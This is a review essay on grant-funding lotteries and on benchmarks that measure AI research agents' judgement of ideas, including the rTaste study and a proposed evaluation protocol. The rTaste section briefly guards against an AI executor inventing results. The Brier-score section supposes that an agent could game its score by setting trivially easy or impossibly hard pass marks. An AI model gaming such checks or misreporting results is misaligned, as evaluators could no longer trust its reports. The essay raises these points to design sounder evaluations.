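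Another argument for lotteries is that they save applicants' time. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) argues that when there are more good projects than grants, researchers waste effort trying to outdo each other's proposals. In a lottery, a proposal only has to be good enough to qualify.

The lottery in New Zealand had little effect on how long people spent on their applications, since they still had to convince a panel. When Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants, 75% said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent, and 16% said they spent less. The German design saves more time because most people never write a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the 2024 round cost applicants, reviewers and staff €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had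 done so. These figures rely on people's own estimates of their hours and on what they said they would have done without a lottery.

The German scheme also gives some support to the claim that lotteries help women. In 2022, when the foundation accepted entries first come, first served, women made 41% of applications and won 38% of grants. In the two lottery rounds, they made 45% of applications and won 47% of grants. But the lottery replaced a first-come system that may have put off people with less free time, so the result is weak evidence of how a lottery compares with ordinary peer review.

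Lotteries may also favour less conventional research. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* finds that partial randomisation weakened the link between winning a grant and the applicant's past citations, and strengthened the link with measures of novelty. The weaker link with citations is almost automatic, since a draw ignores them. The stronger link with novelty is more interesting, though a different mix of applicants could also have caused it.

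Public trust is the other main objection. Nesta, a British innovation charity, notes that some academics dislike taking decisions away from the research community and that a lottery might be politically unacceptable for large facilities. It sees lotteries as most useful when evaluation is expensive relative to the grant, as with small grants for early-stage researchers.

Applicants are divided about lotteries. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 63% accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% didn't, but only 40% accepted it for other types of grant. Winners were much more likely to accept it for Explorer Grants (78%) than applicants the panel had declined (44%), and they were also more likely to answer the survey. Weighting the 2013–2018 responses by how many winners and declined applicants the council had contacted lowers support in that group from 55% to about 50%. Support was 74% among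 the 2019 applicants, who hadn't yet heard their results. Several respondents said they would support wider use if outstanding applications were funded automatically and the draw covered only the rest, which is close to the Swiss design.

German applicants split almost evenly between a lottery-first system and conventional review. They strongly preferred the lottery for the amount of work involved, but only 35% preferred it for fairness and 25% for the quality of the funded projects. Many applicants apparently think it is fairer for someone to read their proposal, although Fang and Casadevall hoped fairness would be the lottery's main attraction.

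## Scoring AI judgement against what researchers chose

Testing a funding panel by lottery or by following up the proposals it rejected takes years. Developers of AI research agents want answers in days, so many score a model by how often it agrees with choices researchers have already made. They hide the choice, ask the model to judge or propose ideas, and use the researchers' choice as the answer key. The records already exist, so the method is inexpensive and can cover thousands of ideas, but a model with better taste than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

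### Journals and reviewers

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) judged each idea by the prestige of the journal that published it. They sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers and turned recent articles into short pitches containing only the research question and the theory behind it. AI models then guessed the tier from the pitch. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

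For each field, they fine-tuned small models (trained existing ones further) on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches labelled with their tiers. The best tuned model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, they also tested people.

| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Best frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
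| 174 junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, which removed 31 of the 120 pitches from the editors' vote. Each pitch got only about three editor ratings, so that vote was also much noisier than a vote of all 48 editors would be.

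The table overstates how much better the tuned model is at judging ideas. It had seen 4,479 examples of where journals draw the lines between tiers, while the other models were given only written instructions. The editors agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on which tier each belonged in. Frontier models did much better when they only had to pick the stronger of two pitches. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%, compared with 84.3% for a tuned version of GPT-4.1 and 76.0% for the same model before tuning. A funder choosing the top 20 of 100 proposals only needs to rank them, so the relevant gain from tuning is closer to eight percentage points than to 28.

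Some of what the models learned may be temporary. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 put about 50% too many of the new pitches in the top tier and scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent articles. Gong, Li and Zhou think journals' standards have risen. Changing fashions in research topics could also explain part of the drop.

The answer key also reflects how well each idea was executed. Editors saw the methods and results, which the pitches leave out, so a good idea that someone tested badly counts as weak. Every pitch came from a published article, so ideas that no journal accepted are missing.

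*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reviewers' scores as the answer key, so it can include rejected work. It draws on submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR between 2022 and 2026, keeping only those that reviewers clearly and consistently rated high or low in soundness. An AI model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results, producing 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

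Twelve AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything not clearly strong, the averages fell to 36.2% and 19.9%, and GPT-5.4 rejected everything. The gap between the two approval rates was about 17 points in both cases, so the stricter instructions made the models reject more proposals without making them much better at telling sound ones from unsound ones.

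The reviewers had read complete papers, so they may have marked down a plan because its results were poor. To check, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models' false approval rate was almost the same against these judgments (64.8%) as against the reviewers' scores for the same proposals (65.3%).

In the published figures, the researchers agreed with the reviewers on about 260 of the 327 proposals. They rejected 92% of the plans that reviewers had marked as unsound, but also 42% of those marked as sound. GPT-5.4, one of the better models, rejected 73% of the unsound plans and 44% of the sound ones under ordinary instructions. The researchers were therefore clearly better than the model at catching bad plans, but rejected sound ones almost as often. Some of what reviewers call soundness probably can't be seen until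 someone has run the experiments.

### Citations

*TastyBench*, an early-stage test of AI models' research taste, uses citations as its answer key. It starts with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and keeps the 38 that proposed better training algorithms for maths, coding or reasoning. It ranks these by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gained citations over its first 15 months. One AI model reduces each abstract to its core idea, without results, and a second model repeatedly chooses the more promising of two ideas. The score is the correlation between the ranking implied by those choices and the citation ranking.

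Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when instructed to maximise citations. Longer summaries of 25 of the papers didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss the results.

The creators caution that citation velocity may reflect the authors' prestige or access to computing power more than the quality of the idea. All the papers describe work that succeeded, so the test can't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. There was no human comparison, so the creators claim only that the models are not superhuman. With only 38 papers, a judge with a true correlation of 0.3 would have less than an even chance of producing a statistically significant result, and even the most generous estimate of the NIH panels' correlation is slightly below 0.3.

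Other researchers have trained models on citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge model that predicts which of two papers will receive more citations. Gong, Li and Zhou prefer to use journals' decisions as labels, because reviewers can't see future citations when they decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

An answer key can also come from measurements instead of opinions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its labels from leaderboards, which are public tables of how well methods scored on standard tests. Small tuned models matched or beat frontier models at predicting which of two ideas did better. Unlike a citation count, a leaderboard result doesn't depend on whether other researchers liked the idea, but leaderboards only include ideas that someone chose to try.

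### What researchers published next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether AI agents propose the research that people went on to do. Agents running on six models, most of them small or cheap, searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (AI models that predict how an environment will respond to actions). They wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team scored against 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

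Citation matching compares the sources that proposals and papers cite. The overlap between a proposal and a paper is the number of sources that both cite divided by the number that either cites. If each cites 20 sources and they share five, the overlap is 5/35, or 14%. Zhong and colleagues find the closest paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each paper, average the overlaps in each direction, and take the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

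Idea matching compares the content of proposals with the content of 2026 papers. An AI model summarises every abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, proposed approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals, and another model decides whether any of them is substantially the same under each heading. Each heading has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on it. In machine learning systems, 43% of papers share a motivation with another paper but only 4% share an approach, so the weights are 1.2 and 4.6. The score is the weighted share of the papers' headings that the proposals match.

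Researchers rarely match each other either. When Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another, the average was about 19% for citations and 12% for ideas, which they call the human level. The AI proposals scored roughly 5% on citations and 2% on ideas, or about 26% and 18% of the human level.

The comparison favours the human researchers in three ways. They could read each other's work during 2026, while the agents' literature stopped in 2025. A research group may also publish several related papers in a year, which then match each other. Finally, each 2026 paper could match any of 1,000 to 5,000 other papers, but only 300 proposals from any one set of agents. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in numbers by generating as many proposals as there were papers with two of the models. The scores rose only gently and levelled off far below the human level.

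The agents were much more likely to match a paper's problem than its solution. For example, one 2026 paper addresses models that are too big for a device's memory, so parts of them must be fetched from slow storage. Its solution was to retrain the model to reuse parts that were already loaded. One AI proposal used the same approach and counted as a match. Another left the model unchanged and loaded parts in advance by predicting which ones would be needed. It didn't count as a match, but the comparison doesn't show that it would have worked less well.

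*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asks narrower questions, such as which of several research directions will gain momentum or how a team should rank its options. The 500 tasks give a model only literature from before a cutoff date, and later papers supply the answers. Many tasks accept several answers. Agents that searched the literature agreed with later research only slightly more than the same models without any documents. With GPT-5.2, for example, the agreement score rose from 0.619 to at most 0.648, while a measure of how persuasive reviewers would find the answers rose from 0.688 to as much as 0.748.

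One agent's answer scored 0.892 for its use of evidence but 0.200 for agreement with what the field later did. The agent ranked tests for robots and other physical AI systems at the bottom of its list because the tools were immature, but they were at the top of the answer key. Tian and colleagues treat this as a failure of foresight, though the low ranking could also have been sensible advice that the field ignored.

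A model can also score well by being vague. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models produce up to five ranked ideas in 624 rounds and checked them against later papers. The older Qwen2.5 models beat both GPT-4.1 and the newer Qwen3.5, but their forecasts were broader in a blinded check. Li and colleagues couldn't say how much of the advantage came from this breadth.

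### The next step in a project

Papers leave out the steps that researchers took and then reversed. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, recovered some of these steps from the public code of NeurIPS conference papers. An AI model grouped the dated changes in each project's code history into research decisions, such as replacing a method or adding an experiment. Most projects had no usable history, so the team's search of about 15,000 papers produced 13,271 decisions from 599 projects. Researchers kept 76.3% of the decisions to the end, replaced 12.1% and abandoned 11.5%.

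The test shows a model the first one, two or three decisions in a project and asks for the next. An AI judge gives up to two points for the right part of the project and up to two for the right kind of action. It ignores details, so raising a setting to 16 counts the same as raising it to 32. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 1.33 out of 4. With written advice that another model had distilled from 19 other projects' histories, it averaged 1.62. The average stayed at 1.33 with advice distilled only from the finished papers, and was 1.35 with advice from histories in scrambled order. The order of researchers' decisions therefore seems to contain information that papers lack.

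A prediction can earn full marks for matching a step that the researcher later regretted, and researchers may have regretted nearly a quarter of the steps. A better test of taste would use the same records to check whether a model can predict which decisions researchers will abandon. That test would still cover only projects that ended in a NeurIPS paper, and it would miss options that a researcher considered but never coded.

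### Ideas that nobody pursued

All these keys mark a passed-over idea as wrong, or leave it out, because nobody pursued it. Suppose the answer key is the 20 proposals that a panel funded out of 100. If the panel's scores have a validity of 0.3, a judge with perfect foresight would pick six or seven of the same proposals. If the reliability between panels is 0.5, a second, ordinary panel would pick about nine. The perfect judge would therefore score lower than the ordinary panel, and software that copied the first panel's habits would get full marks.

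More generally, if a model's scores have a correlation of c with the panel's, and the panel's scores have a validity of v, the model's own validity can be anywhere in the range

cv ± √((1 − c²)(1 − v²))

With c = 0.9 and v = 0.3, the range is −0.15 to 0.69, so a model that agrees closely with the panel could be useless or far better than the panel.

Gong, Li and Zhou argue that a field's record is a better guide than any single reviewer because it pools thousands of judgments. Pooling reduces the independent errors that made the NeurIPS committees disagree, but not errors that a whole field shares, such as undervaluing novel work.

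Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that matching measures agreement with a community's choices, not scientific merit. To find out whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they asked 11 reviewers to rate 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. Each document received two reviews. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

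| | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals that matched a paper | 66 | 54 | 39 |
| AI proposals with no match | 61 | 47 | 38 |
| 2026 papers that matched a proposal | 74 | 69 | 50 |
| 2026 papers with no match | 76 | 72 | 49 |

Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were the least likely to succeed, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions. The result is evidence against the idea that the agents had many brilliant proposals that researchers had missed. But the gap in expected success between matched and unmatched proposals was eight points, which is only about two standard errors if ratings vary by about 25 points between reviews, and the overall ratings were nearly identical.

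The review also couldn't fully separate an idea's quality from its source. Reviewers thought 86% of the AI proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so they may have marked down proposals for sounding like AI. The papers also had an advantage in feasibility, because researchers had already run the experiments and could drop whatever didn't work, while nobody had tried the proposals. Finally, the reviewers belong to the research community whose choices form the answer key, so they probably share some of its blind spots.

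The ratings of the six models give more reason to doubt matching as a measure of quality. A developer who picked a model by its matching score would have chosen Llama 4 Scout, which matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the fewest and received the highest rating, 46.9, close to the papers' average of 49.5. Each model had only 16 proposals in the review, so the exact order means little.

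Some tests avoid the problem by using questions whose right answer is known in advance. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and changed them so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. This shows, without relying on reviewers' opinions, that the model can spot a glaring flaw, but it doesn't show whether the model can pick the better of two sound ideas. Testing that would require running the experiments.

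### Models that already know the answer

A second problem with tests on past decisions is that the model may have read about the outcome during training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls this temporal knowledge leakage. Researchers who test financial forecasts on past data have studied this problem most. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the model's memory from leakage through its search tools, which may return pages updated after the supposed date of the forecast.

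Search is easier to control than memory, because a tester can restrict the model to a fixed set of old documents. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) models the contamination of a forecast as proportional both to how strongly the model has memorised the outcome and to how much it tends to use memorised outcomes when forecasting. If the model doesn't use them, the memory does no harm. A tester can therefore check whether forecasts look more contaminated for the events that the model remembers best. *All Leaks Count* instead splits the model's reasoning into separate claims and dates each one.

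A developer's stated training cutoff may not be enough to rule out contamination. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports signs of it in GPT-5.5 near the boundary of the model's training data.

Leakage should raise a model's score, so it is a bigger worry when a model does well. The models in *TastyBench* probably had a chance to learn how the 2024 papers had fared, and they still did badly. In *IdeaTaste*, four of the six models were released in 2026 and may have seen some of the papers in the key. The two models trained earlier matched more ideas than those four (3.1% compared with 1.7%), which is reassuring, though the models differ in many other ways.

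Zhong and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison within one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose training data end in March 2026. If the model had relied on memory, it should have matched papers from January to March better than later ones. It did so in nine of 16 comparisons, measured relative to the human level for each period, about what chance would produce.

Tian and colleagues searched 5,000 ForeSci answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for names that first appeared after the cutoff. They checked the 117 possible cases by hand and concluded that none was leakage. But a model could remember which topic had become popular and choose it without using any of those names, and this search wouldn't catch that.

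Leakage could matter more for the project histories that Gong, Gu and colleagues collected, because the code and finished papers were public and the model may have seen both. It should have less effect on their comparison of different kinds of advice, since the same model made all the predictions.

The only complete protection is to collect the model's answers before the outcomes exist. Zhong and colleagues run a public leaderboard that scores proposals against the papers researchers publish afterwards. A model that enters in December 2026 would get its score during 2027, and by then its developer will probably have replaced it.

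## Running the experiments that an AI research agent ranked last

Testing the ideas that nobody pursued would show whether they work, and it is practical if each test is cheap enough. Kanke paid an average of $15 for an AI agent to propose five small experiments and for another AI model to run them all, or $24 when a team of agents wrote the proposals. At $3 to $5 per experiment, researchers can run the passed-over ones instead of guessing how they would have turned out.

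### How rTaste filled in every outcome

Kanke ran *rTaste* in October 2026 with six models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model started from seven papers on language processing that had come out in August and September, too recently for an agent to find and copy much follow-up work. It handled every paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a team in which two instances drafted experiments, a third criticised the drafts and a fourth chose the final five. One provider refused the single-agent requests for one paper, so the study has 83 sets of five experiments, or 415 in total.

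For each experiment, the agent wrote down a hypothesis, a method and a pass mark, a number that the result had to exceed (or, in a few cases, stay below). Once all five plans were final, the agent estimated the probability that each would pass and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. Fresh instances of all six models then did the same forecasting and ranking using only the paper and the plans.

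A separate model, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote and ran the code. It received one plan at a time, without the ranking or the forecasts, and every experiment had the same time limit. To guard against invented results, Kanke deleted the numbers that came with the code and reran it on a new machine. Only three of the 415 experiments produced no result.

Three auditor models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) then checked whether each experiment followed its plan and whether its evidence was valid. They also rated its research value from 0 to 3 and ranked each set of five by value. Two models searched for earlier work that had answered the same question. Kanke calls an experiment sound, valuable and new if it passed the auditors' checks, had a median value rating of at least 2 and did not closely repeat earlier work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) met this standard.

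### What the rankings added

In 38% of the sets, the agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% expected from random picks. Under the normal model, picking the best of five that often requires a validity of about 0.44, which is higher than the estimates for NIH panels.

But picking the experiment that the agent wrote first would have worked nearly as well. The agent's first choice was the most valued experiment only 3 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15. The two picks were the same in 47% of the sets, so they differed in only about 44 sets. A fresh instance of the same model, which hadn't searched the literature or read the code, also picked the most valued experiment about as often.

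This result doesn't show that the agents lack research taste. An agent may well write down its best idea first, in which case the order of writing already reflects its judgment and a later ranking adds little. It does suggest that a developer would gain little from a separate ranking step. Judging by the width of the interval, confirming a true advantage of 3 points would take roughly 20 to 30 times as many seed papers. Proposing and running the 415 experiments cost about $1,600, so a study that size might cost $30,000 to $50,000, less than many single grants, before paying for the judges and auditors.

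The first choice was sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick, partly because the agents tended to start with obvious ideas. Kanke had each model list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper. These lists included 61% of the experiments written first and 35% of those written fifth. For one paper, about a faster way for a model to generate text, all eight sets of experiments from the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument.

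The auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, so the agents' success with them may partly reflect a shared preference for safe experiments. The agents' first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. In a later review, Kanke found that 73 of the 194 good experiments both went beyond the paper and were not obvious. The agents ranked such experiments first about as often as chance would, and the fresh instances did so less often. These rankings don't help a developer who wants an agent to find new directions.

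### Forecasts and the Brier score

The agents also stated probabilities, which Kanke scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that gives an experiment a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

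The agents' forecasts scored 0.192, where lower is better. Giving every experiment the pass rate of the other six papers scored 0.240, so the agents' forecasts were somewhat informative. They scored only 0.006 better than fresh instances of the same models, with a confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the probabilities from all six fresh instances scored better than the agents, at 0.179.

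| Model that wrote the plans | Share that passed | Agent's own forecasts | Fresh instance of the same model | Always forecasting that model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.210 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.248 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
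| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.206 |

The last column uses pass rates that nobody knew beforehand. It averages about 0.22, so nearly half of the agents' advantage over the base rate could come from knowing how strict each model tends to be. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the edge of a confidence interval to clear the pass mark, while the other models mostly compared a single estimate with it. GPT-6 Luna would have done better by giving every experiment a 29% chance of passing. The four larger models forecast Luna's experiments much better than Luna did, scoring between 0.170 and 0.203.

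Passing is also a poor measure of whether an experiment was worth running. Reviewers thought that half of the sound experiments that failed still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, and that 20% of those that passed were inconclusive. In one case, four sets tested the same claim and all the results supported it, but three passed because their pass mark was a difference of 5 points, while the fourth failed because its mark was 8 points. An agent could improve its Brier score by choosing pass marks that are trivially easy or impossibly hard, so if a test rewards good forecasts, someone other than the agent should set the pass marks.

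### What rTaste can't settle

Models did all the judging in Kanke's study, and two of the three auditors were also models under test. The auditors saw an experiment's results before they rated its value. They were instructed not to rank by whether an experiment had passed, but among sound experiments they still ranked those that passed above those that didn't, mostly because the passes gave clearer evidence. This may be reasonable, but an agent could then score well with the auditors by choosing whatever is likely to pass.

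Kanke tested the auditors by having another model hide a known defect in copies of ten experiments. A majority of them flagged eight of the copies and none of the originals. The auditors agreed less well on ordinary cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.56 to 0.69 for research value but only from 0.09 to 0.32 for whether an experiment had followed its plan. The two novelty judges had a kappa of 0.27. One flagged 117 experiments as too close to earlier work, while the other flagged 28.

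The study had no human researchers to compare the agents with. The rankings also had no consequences, because all five experiments would run regardless, and the agents knew this. An agent with money for only one experiment might choose more carefully. Other studies address some of these gaps, but none addresses all of them.

### Comparing models with people

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, needed no auditors because they scored answers against measured results. Each of their 500 questions describes an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a small neural network on it, and the model has to pick the recipe that will do best. They had already run every recipe with ten random seeds, so they knew how the losing recipes performed too. The best models were right about 76% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

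Ten machine learning researchers each answered 50 of the questions and averaged 51%. The best scored 66%, but a score on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the highest of ten scores is partly luck. The models weren't better on every kind of question. When the recipes differed only in the network's design, the best researcher was right 65% of the time, compared with 58% to 61% for leading models and 38% for GPT-6 Astra.

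These models seem much better at choosing than the agents in *rTaste*, but their questions were easier because Ren and colleagues kept only those where one recipe won with all ten seeds, which ruled out close calls. The models also didn't have to come up with the recipes. Their accuracy fell to between 46% and 50% on pairs of questions where changing only the dataset changed the winner.

*TasteVal* compares models with experts on longer projects. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the best training data for a language model. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor or 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budgets. They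 took the best human attempt on each problem as the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Two attempts rarely end with equal scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower final score. If the expert finished with 80 after 40 hours and the model first reached 80 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 2. If the model finished with 70 after 40 hours and the expert first reached 70 after 10 hours, it is 0.25.

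Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the human experts. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results relative to the expert's has improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends can differ because progress on a problem usually slows with time, so a modest improvement in a model's experiments may let it match the expert's final score much sooner without ending far ahead.

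*TasteVal* measures whether a model makes good use of a computing budget, which is part of what a developer wants to know. It doesn't measure selection as *rTaste* does, because nobody runs the experiments that the model considered and dropped. A high multiplier could come from picking better experiments, reading the results more carefully or cancelling bad runs sooner. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) argues more generally that a final result alone doesn't show which choices along the way were good. *TasteVal* also fixes the problems in advance, so it doesn't measure whether a model would choose a problem worth solving.

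Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting on 1,173 experiments from these attempts. The models have closed about half the gap between the error from predicting the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. Some model or person had chosen to run each of these experiments, so the selective labels problem remains. A model might forecast them well and still misjudge the ideas that everyone dropped.

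### When people carried out the ideas

Before agents could run experiments cheaply, testing ideas without selecting them first meant paying people to do it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within their chosen topic. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it, which expert reviewers scored without knowing where the idea had come from. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus per project, the researchers' pay came to about $115,000.

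Before anyone tried these ideas, other reviewers had given the AI ideas an average of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. After the work was done, the AI ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, but the human ideas' later lead was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues treated each idea as one data point.

Reviewers had tended to assume that ideas would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments showed improvements, but many of the experiments showed none. Six of the AI ideas also called for evaluation by human experts or native speakers, which impressed the early reviewers but cost too much to carry out. Removing these six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

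The overall scores from before and after the work had almost no correlation, at −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. With so few projects, the intervals run from about −0.48 to 0.33 for AI ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas, so a correlation of 0.3 is still possible for both. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any benchmark that scores ideas by reviewers' opinions before anyone has tried them. The AI model dates from 2024, so the gap between AI and human ideas may be different now, but human reviewers probably still have the same difficulty judging untested ideas.

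### Letting the choice decide what runs

Most AI agents for machine learning research decide which ideas to keep by running every candidate, according to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). This is wasteful when each run takes hours. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a selector, a language model that at each step picks one of 15 candidate programs to run. They used an existing model without further training, showed it the candidates along with earlier programs and their scores, and had it compare the candidates in pairs until one was left.

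The agent worked on 20 machine learning tasks for 24 hours each, and Foster and colleagues repeated each task ten times. On their scale, the worst agent on record scores 0 and the best published result scores 1. To find the ceiling on the agent's score, they also ran all 15 candidates at each step and kept the best, counting only that candidate's running time toward the 24 hours.

| How the agent picked one of 15 candidates | Final score | Share of the possible gain |
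|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| Selector that reads the candidates | 0.711 | 42% |
| Selector that also runs short trials | 0.729 | 70% |
| Run all 15 and keep the best | 0.748 | 100% |

The improvements are small in absolute terms. A randomly chosen attempt with a selector beat one without a selector about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But with either selector, the agent matched the unaided agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. Short trials seem especially useful. In a separate test on pairs of past programs, leading models picked the better program 65% to 67% of the time by reading alone, and a vote among three of them reached 68%. A model that could run trials for five minutes reached 79%, and 84% when it had four hours.

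Foster and colleagues also report the selection advantage, which is the chosen candidate's score minus the average of its batch. This is the gain over chance from the breeder's equation, measured directly instead of estimated. It correlated at 0.55 with an attempt's final score, so attempts that picked better candidates at each step tended to end with better results.

Their test on past programs had a subtler version of the selective labels problem. They labelled each program by the best score that it or any later modification of it reached. The earlier agents had spent more time modifying programs that started well, so programs that started poorly had less chance of reaching a high score. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this bias and rest their main claims on the live runs. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) studies the same kind of choice and tests whether better forecasts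 of results lead to better selection under a fixed budget.

Results from whole batches can also train the model that comes up with ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026) ran 128 or 256 ideas at a time and rewarded the model according to how well each one worked. On a task of improving a small model's maths, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds of training, but the best idea in each round didn't get better.

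The model had learned to favor safe, simple ideas. On a second task, 51 of the first 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 of 128 were. Si and colleagues gave failed runs a score of zero, and complicated ideas failed more often, so the model proposed fewer of them. Scoring selectors only by their average result risks pushing them toward safe ideas too.

### A protocol for scoring an agent's choices

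*rTaste* ran everything but its rankings had no consequences, while the choices in *TasteVal* had consequences but left the rejected ideas untested. Kanke proposes that the next study give an agent a fixed budget to spend on its own experiments, and give human researchers the same budget for comparison. Adding a sample of the rejected experiments would combine the strengths of the two designs:

1. The evaluator gives the agent a problem and enough computing time for about one in five of its ideas.
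2. Before each choice, software logs every candidate in the order the agent wrote it, with its forecast, its rank and what the agent knew at the time. The agent can't edit the log afterwards.
3. The agent runs what it chooses and uses the results to plan its next step.
4. After each choice, the evaluator draws one of the rejected candidates at random. A separate executor runs it outside the agent's budget, with the same time limit and the same number of retries, and the agent never sees the result.
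5. The evaluator scores all the results by a rule fixed in advance, using a measured outcome where there is one. Any human or AI graders don't know which experiments the agent chose.
6. The evaluator compares the agent's hit rate with those of a random pick, the candidate written first and the choice of a fresh instance that has read only the log. The last two may pick candidates outside the random sample, so the executor has to run those as well.

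Suppose an agent makes 80 choices, each from five candidates, running 80 experiments and rejecting 320. The evaluator samples one rejected candidate from each set and runs it. If 32 of the 80 chosen experiments and 16 of the 80 sampled ones turn out well, then about 64 of the 320 rejected candidates would have turned out well. That makes about 96 good experiments out of 400, or 24%. The agent's hit rate of 40% is therefore about 16 points better than random picking, and it chose about a third of the good experiments.

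The hit rate is 20 percentage points higher among chosen experiments than among rejected ones, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 34. Under the normal model, if an agent with a validity of 0.3 picks one of five candidates, its pick should beat a random reject by about 0.44 standard deviations. Detecting that difference takes about 83 choices, and running 83 rejected experiments at *rTaste* prices would cost a few hundred dollars. Detecting an advantage over the candidate written first would take far more choices, because the agent so often picks that candidate.

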